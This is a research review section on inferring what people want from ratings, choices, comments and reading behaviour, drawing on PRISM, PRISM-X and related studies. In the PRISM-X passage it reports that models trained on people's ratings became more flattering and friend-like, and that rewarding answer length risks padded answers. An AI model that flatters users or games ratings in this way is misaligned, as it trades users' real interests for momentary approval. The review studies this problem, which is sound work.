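Most experiments so far have simulated people whose goals the researchers wrote, so the researchers could check an inferred goal against the true one. They can't do this with real people, so they compare people's choices with what those people said they wanted, or use some of a person's choices to predict others.

### Stated priorities and ratings in PRISM

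The PRISM conversations, collected in late 2023, allow both comparisons. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the ratings of 1,396 participants living in 35 countries. Before talking to any model, participants rated how important it was to them that answers be factual, helpful, safe, creative, well written, in line with their own values, and open to several viewpoints. They then each held up to seven conversations. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 of these scores. After each conversation, participants also rated their favourite answer on the seven qualities and reported how much each had mattered to their choice.

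The answers in one conversation respond to the same message from the same person, so comparing them removes the effect of some people scoring more generously or asking easier questions than others.

Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were meant to stand in for the seven qualities in the survey. For example, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words as a sign of factual content, and cautionary phrases as a sign of safety. The other five features, including length and formatting, didn't correspond to any of those qualities.

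If people reward what they say they value, those who say safety matters more to them should give more points for cautionary phrases. Chen and colleagues found no clear sign of this on average across the seven qualities. People who rated a quality one standard deviation more important gave an extra 0.09 points for its text measure, with a standard error of 0.08.

The result was different when Chen and colleagues measured the qualities by people's impressions. They used a random half of the participants to estimate how factual, creative and so on each of the 21 models seemed, then examined the other half's scores. People who gave creativity a high priority gave relatively higher scores to models that the first half had found creative. Averaged across the seven qualities, this effect was 0.93 points, compared with −0.06 when they paired each priority with the wrong quality.

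People's stated priorities therefore reflect something about what they reward, but the text measures mostly failed to capture it. The number of cautionary phrases was almost unrelated to how safe people found an answer, as was the count of numbers and capitalised words to how factual they found it. An analyst could make the same mistake with battery cells by using the toxicity figure to measure how much a team cares about safety, when the team judges safety by the supplier's reputation.

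The comparison somewhat favors impressions over the text measures, because averaging many people's impressions removes a lot of noise. The effect is small even when measured by impressions. In a typical conversation, 52 points separated the best answer from the worst.

### Length, lists and refusals

Of all the features, length was the most strongly associated with scores. Among answers to the same message, those a standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for the other features and for which model wrote them. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.93 points higher, and phrases of refusal with scores 2.14 points lower. The survey hadn't asked about any of these features.

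People seem more likely to want something that length provides or suggests than length itself. Participants found longer answers more factual and more balanced, and answers with lists more helpful. PRISM also instructed the models to keep answers under 50 words, so a slightly longer answer probably often had room for a useful detail that a shorter one left out.

As in the earlier example of wanting the cell or wanting the van, two different goals can fit the same scores. Someone who wants information, and treats length as a sign of it, may give these answers the same scores as someone who enjoys reading. The two would disagree about a padded answer, and a model trained on the scores might well learn to write padded answers.

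The reasons that participants gave for their choices don't show whether length influenced those choices. The reasons closely followed participants' own ratings of the answers' qualities and were almost unrelated to measured features such as length. But a participant who found an answer more informative because it was longer would honestly report choosing it for being informative.

The participants' written comments were more useful. Some asked for shorter answers and some for longer ones. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The relative importance participants had assigned to the seven qualities didn't predict how they treated length. Asking people directly about length is probably a better way for a developer to learn how long they like their answers.

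### Predicting one person's next choice

Participants differed in how much they rewarded length. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spreads their scores, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers.

Identifying those people is much harder. Half the participants had six conversations or fewer. Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations into two halves and estimated the person's weights from each. Averaged over the twelve features, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.02. Their simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with so little data. Even if people differ as much as the analysis suggests, the correlation for length should be only about 0.044.

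A standard formula for the reliability of tests gives a rough idea of how much data would be enough. Each half contained about three conversations, so for real differences between people to account for half the variation in the estimated weights on length, an analyst would need about

3 × (1 − 0.044) / 0.044 ≈ 65 conversations per person

Chen and colleagues also tested whether knowing something about a person helps predict which answers that person will prefer. They started with a pooled model, which picked the higher-scored answer in 65.8% of pairs from conversations it hadn't seen, and then added different kinds of personal information.

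| What they added or changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The person's comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| The person's written wishes for an AI | +0.06 |
| Feature weights from the person's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
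| A better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

An improvement of 0.13 percentage points is one more correct prediction in about 770 pairs. Of the personal additions, only the comments gave an improvement with a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. That result could be due to chance, because it was one of twelve such comparisons.

The better pooled model made one more correct prediction in about every 90 pairs. It combines many small decision trees, so it can learn that a feature matters more in some conversations than in others. Participants' scores shared some patterns of this kind. For instance, participants rewarded length more when they had written a long message or were discussing a controversial topic.

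The individual differences were real, so these results don't show that people want much the same things. But the differences were estimated too poorly to be useful, and adding a badly estimated weight to a prediction can easily make it worse. The personal weights slightly improved predictions of the scores themselves, but not of which answer would score higher.

### The same people two years later

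*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants in September 2025 to test whether they preferred models that had learned from their own ratings. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The second was the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third had the same kind of training but also learned a short numerical code for each participant. The fourth was a generic Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions.

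| Model | Favourite after one answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Generic, with a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's ratings, and the personal code added about 1.5 points out of 100. Changes in people's preferences are unlikely to explain why the code added so little, because 92% of the returning participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still described their preferences.

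Participants here also favored longer answers. The odds that they would choose an answer rose by a factor of 1.57 with each extra 100 characters. The trained models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the model with a description. Adjusting for length removed much of the advantage of training on everyone's ratings, but the model with the personal code kept a clear lead over the generic one.

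Training also made the models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both. Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects. The ratings reflect what people enjoyed during a conversation of a few minutes, so a model trained on them may learn to provide immediate enjoyment at the expense of people's longer-term goals.

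The study also compared several measures of preference. Participants rated the conversations, ranked them, and stated the most they would pay for each model. Ratings and stated payments agreed on the favourite 72% of the time. But the model a participant wrote to first, or wrote to most, matched these explicit favourites only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from the four. A solver that treated heavy use as a sign of preference would usually have picked the wrong favourite.

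Even participants' explicit answers didn't fully agree. A participant's ratings and ranking, given in the same sitting, put the same model first in 69% of cases. Other methods are therefore unlikely to predict people's rankings much better than their own ratings do.

Kirk and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to play each participant, using the participant's profile. When it read the real conversations and ranked the four models, its overall results were very close to the human ones, but it picked the individual participant's favourite only 40% of the time. When it held its own conversations, this fell to 32%. Several experiments described earlier, including the tests of UPSHIFT and the sign estimator, used language models in place of users. Their results are probably more reliable for whole populations than for individuals.

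### Values and styles that always go together

People often reward a style and a deeper quality at the same time. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models infer a preference for the style or for the deeper quality from a record of choices. The choices came from invented users, so the results are evidence about how models interpret a record, not about what people want.

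Suppose a user always picks an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model is given up to 40 such choices, then has to predict a new one in which the styles are swapped, so that the assistant that avoids harm writes informally and the fair one writes formally. It should predict the first if it infers that the user cares about avoiding harm, and the second if it infers that the user likes formal writing. The benchmark covers eleven values and twenty pairs of opposite styles, in settings such as healthcare, finance and law.

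Ashkinaze and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, and two sizes of Llama 3. The nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

This doesn't mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time, because the choices they saw fit both explanations equally well. By Bayes' rule,

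odds of value over style, after the examples = odds before × P(examples | value) / P(examples | style)

The last fraction is 1 however many examples there are, so a model that starts with odds of 30 to 70 should end with the same odds. The results fit this almost exactly, as the models followed the value 31% of the time with the fewest examples and 30% of the time with 20 or 40. The score therefore measures the model's default guess about people. A few choices between assistants with the same style would have distinguished the two explanations.

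A default guess still matters because real records are often just as ambiguous, but it's less clear that the value is the better guess. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable. They checked their materials with human participants, who matched options to values well. But those participants were told which value the user preferred, so their answers don't show what people would guess from the ambiguous examples.

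Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the low score, which rose only to 33% when Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told the models to go by the deeper value. The models could match options to named values, so they probably had trouble working out which value the examples shared. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the score to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the styles.

All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier. Current models are far more capable and may be much better at naming the value behind a set of choices, and they may have a different default. But no model, however capable, could determine from these examples which explanation is true.

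### Why people accept suggestions

Accepting a suggestion may reflect neither a value nor a taste for a style. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that the researchers had told to argue one side suggested text whenever the participants paused for about two seconds. Afterwards, the participants watched a replay of their session and explained what they were thinking at each point.

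Many participants accepted suggestions because they agreed with them, or at least didn't disagree. Some admired the prose. Others found judging a finished sentence less work than writing one. One participant explained, "For me, suggestions are more like a default." Two came to trust the assistant enough to start accepting suggestions without reading to the end. A participant who disliked the assistant's opinions accepted a few suggestions anyway to see how the tool worked, while already thinking about how to delete them.

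An adoption record would show all of these as acceptances. Rejections are equally ambiguous. One writer rejected a suggestion they considered fine because they wanted to make the point in their own words, and others objected to the interruption.

The suggestions also changed what people wanted to write. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Bhat and colleagues found the same tendency in logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. People given suggestions in favour of social media wrote more about keeping in touch across the world, while those given suggestions against it wrote more about addiction and bullying. Revealed-preference theory assumes that people have a ranking before they see the options, but some of these writers seem to have formed their opinion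 while reading the suggestions.

People may misremember why they did something, even with a replay to help them. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment in a university course. In the main comparison, 129 students each wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and received eight suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound and four were deliberately flawed, including one that offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. About half the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the rest also had to write a short reason for each decision.

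| Group | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason required | 81% | 65% | 31% |
| Reason required | 86% | 41% | 16% |

People were randomly assigned to give reasons or not, so the two groups should have had similar goals. But an analyst who modeled each group as one Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 would conclude that the first group valued a flawed suggestion 0.6 more than no change (ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.6), and that the second valued it 0.4 less (ln(0.41/0.59) = −0.4).

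A default tendency to accept, as in Xing's model, can explain the reversal. For a single person, a different noise level can't, because noise moves an acceptance rate towards 50% but never past it. If writing a reason weakens the tendency to accept, the second group's choices are the better guide to what both groups wanted. But this conclusion relies on knowing that the suggestions were flawed, which a solver's developers usually wouldn't know.

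Response times could mislead the analyst further by making the least careful students look the keenest. Among students who didn't have to give reasons, those who accepted everything typically took 53 seconds over all eight decisions, while the others took two minutes.

The written reasons didn't reveal much either. The most common reason for accepting a flawed suggestion was vague approval, such as "it's reasonable", and some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same few words. Having to give a reason seems to have done more to improve the students' choices than to explain them.

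### Ratings without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many recorded preferences aren't real preferences. They say a rating may reflect a real preference, but it may also come from someone who has no opinion and answers because they were asked, who forms an opinion on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, or who misreads the question or the task.

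Researchers searched PRISM for cases where the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges more than once. They found 683 such pairs, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the text was exactly the same both times. The researchers attributed 25 of these 44 to the person having no opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to problems with the task, and only 1 to a real preference that hadn't settled.

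These proportions don't apply to PRISM as a whole, because they describe only cases selected for being inconsistent. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement of whether an exchange gave people anything to have a preference about. PRISM participants usually scored several answers at once, so the same greeting might get 100 beside three broken replies and 10 beside three better ones. Inconsistent scores could therefore reflect a comparison with the other answers rather than the absence of a preference.

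Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Raters less consistent than the median gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

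If inconsistent people lean in one direction, collecting more data won't cancel out their errors. However, part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. People who find almost everything harmful will therefore tend to count as consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would produce a better reward model.

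Saravanan and colleagues propose repeating questions and letting people abstain, which would show whether someone who scores a greeting 10 and then 100 has changed their mind or never cared.

### Mouse and eye movements

Explicit ratings are rare outside experiments. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The researchers tested whether the way people read can make up for the missing ratings. They recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers and used the workers' webcams to estimate where they were looking. The workers asked language models questions and, in 695 cases, chose between two answers shown side by side.

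A trained model given only the text predicted the preferred answer 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The models that wrote the answers were all fairly good, so the answers rarely differed in obvious ways. Adding the reading data raised the accuracy to 64%. That figure is probably a little too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful signals using all the data, including the test cases. With every signal included, the accuracy was 61%.

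Mouse movements helped more than eye movements. This seems to be largely because people have to move the mouse over a long answer to scroll through it, which shows how far they have read. People tended to read further into answers they preferred.

A solver could use such data to tell easily whether someone had noticed an option before passing it over, which matters a great deal in the models of limited attention. The data are less useful for inferring the reasons for a choice. An engineer may spend ten minutes on a design because it is promising or because its cooling diagram is confusing. The workers also knew they would have to pick an answer, so they may have read more carefully than ordinary users do.

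Asking people what they prefer can be much more direct than watching what they choose, since one question about dietary restrictions could reveal what might take many restaurant choices to infer. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), language models questioned simulated users to uncover hidden preferences, such as avoiding spicy food. The models succeeded in 32% to 98% of cases, depending on the task and the number of preferences. But the simulated users had fixed preferences and always told the truth, and the preferences of returning PRISM participants were harder to determine.

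### From rated text to adopted designs

Almost all of this evidence concerns text, and most of it comes from people who knew they were being asked for their opinion. A record of adopted designs alone contains less information per choice. Someone who scores four answers can put them in any of 24 orders, which provides up to 4.6 bits. Picking one of the four provides at most 2 bits, and accepting or declining a single suggestion at most 1. The scores also show roughly how much the person preferred one answer to another. PRISM's conversations were often about politics, religion or family, so they touched on far more of what people care about than a choice between battery cells does.

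Even with scores, comments and stated priorities, PRISM improved predictions of individual choices by only a fraction of a percentage point. We should expect to learn less about a person's wider goals from a short adoption record than from PRISM.

One advantage of technical records is that engineers often judge cells by the same figures an analyst would use, such as cost and energy density, whereas nobody has a good formula for whether an answer seems creative. The weights on a few figures should be easier to estimate than the weights on twelve rough measures of text, as long as the figures vary.

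Some technical records are also much longer. The van maker made four choices in a month and would need more than a year to make 65 at that rate, while a programmer may accept or decline that many suggestions in a day. But the programmer is more like the writers who accepted text because it was already there. People may often think least about each choice when they make the most of them, so a long log from a coding assistant could give a very precise estimate of a habit rather than a goal.
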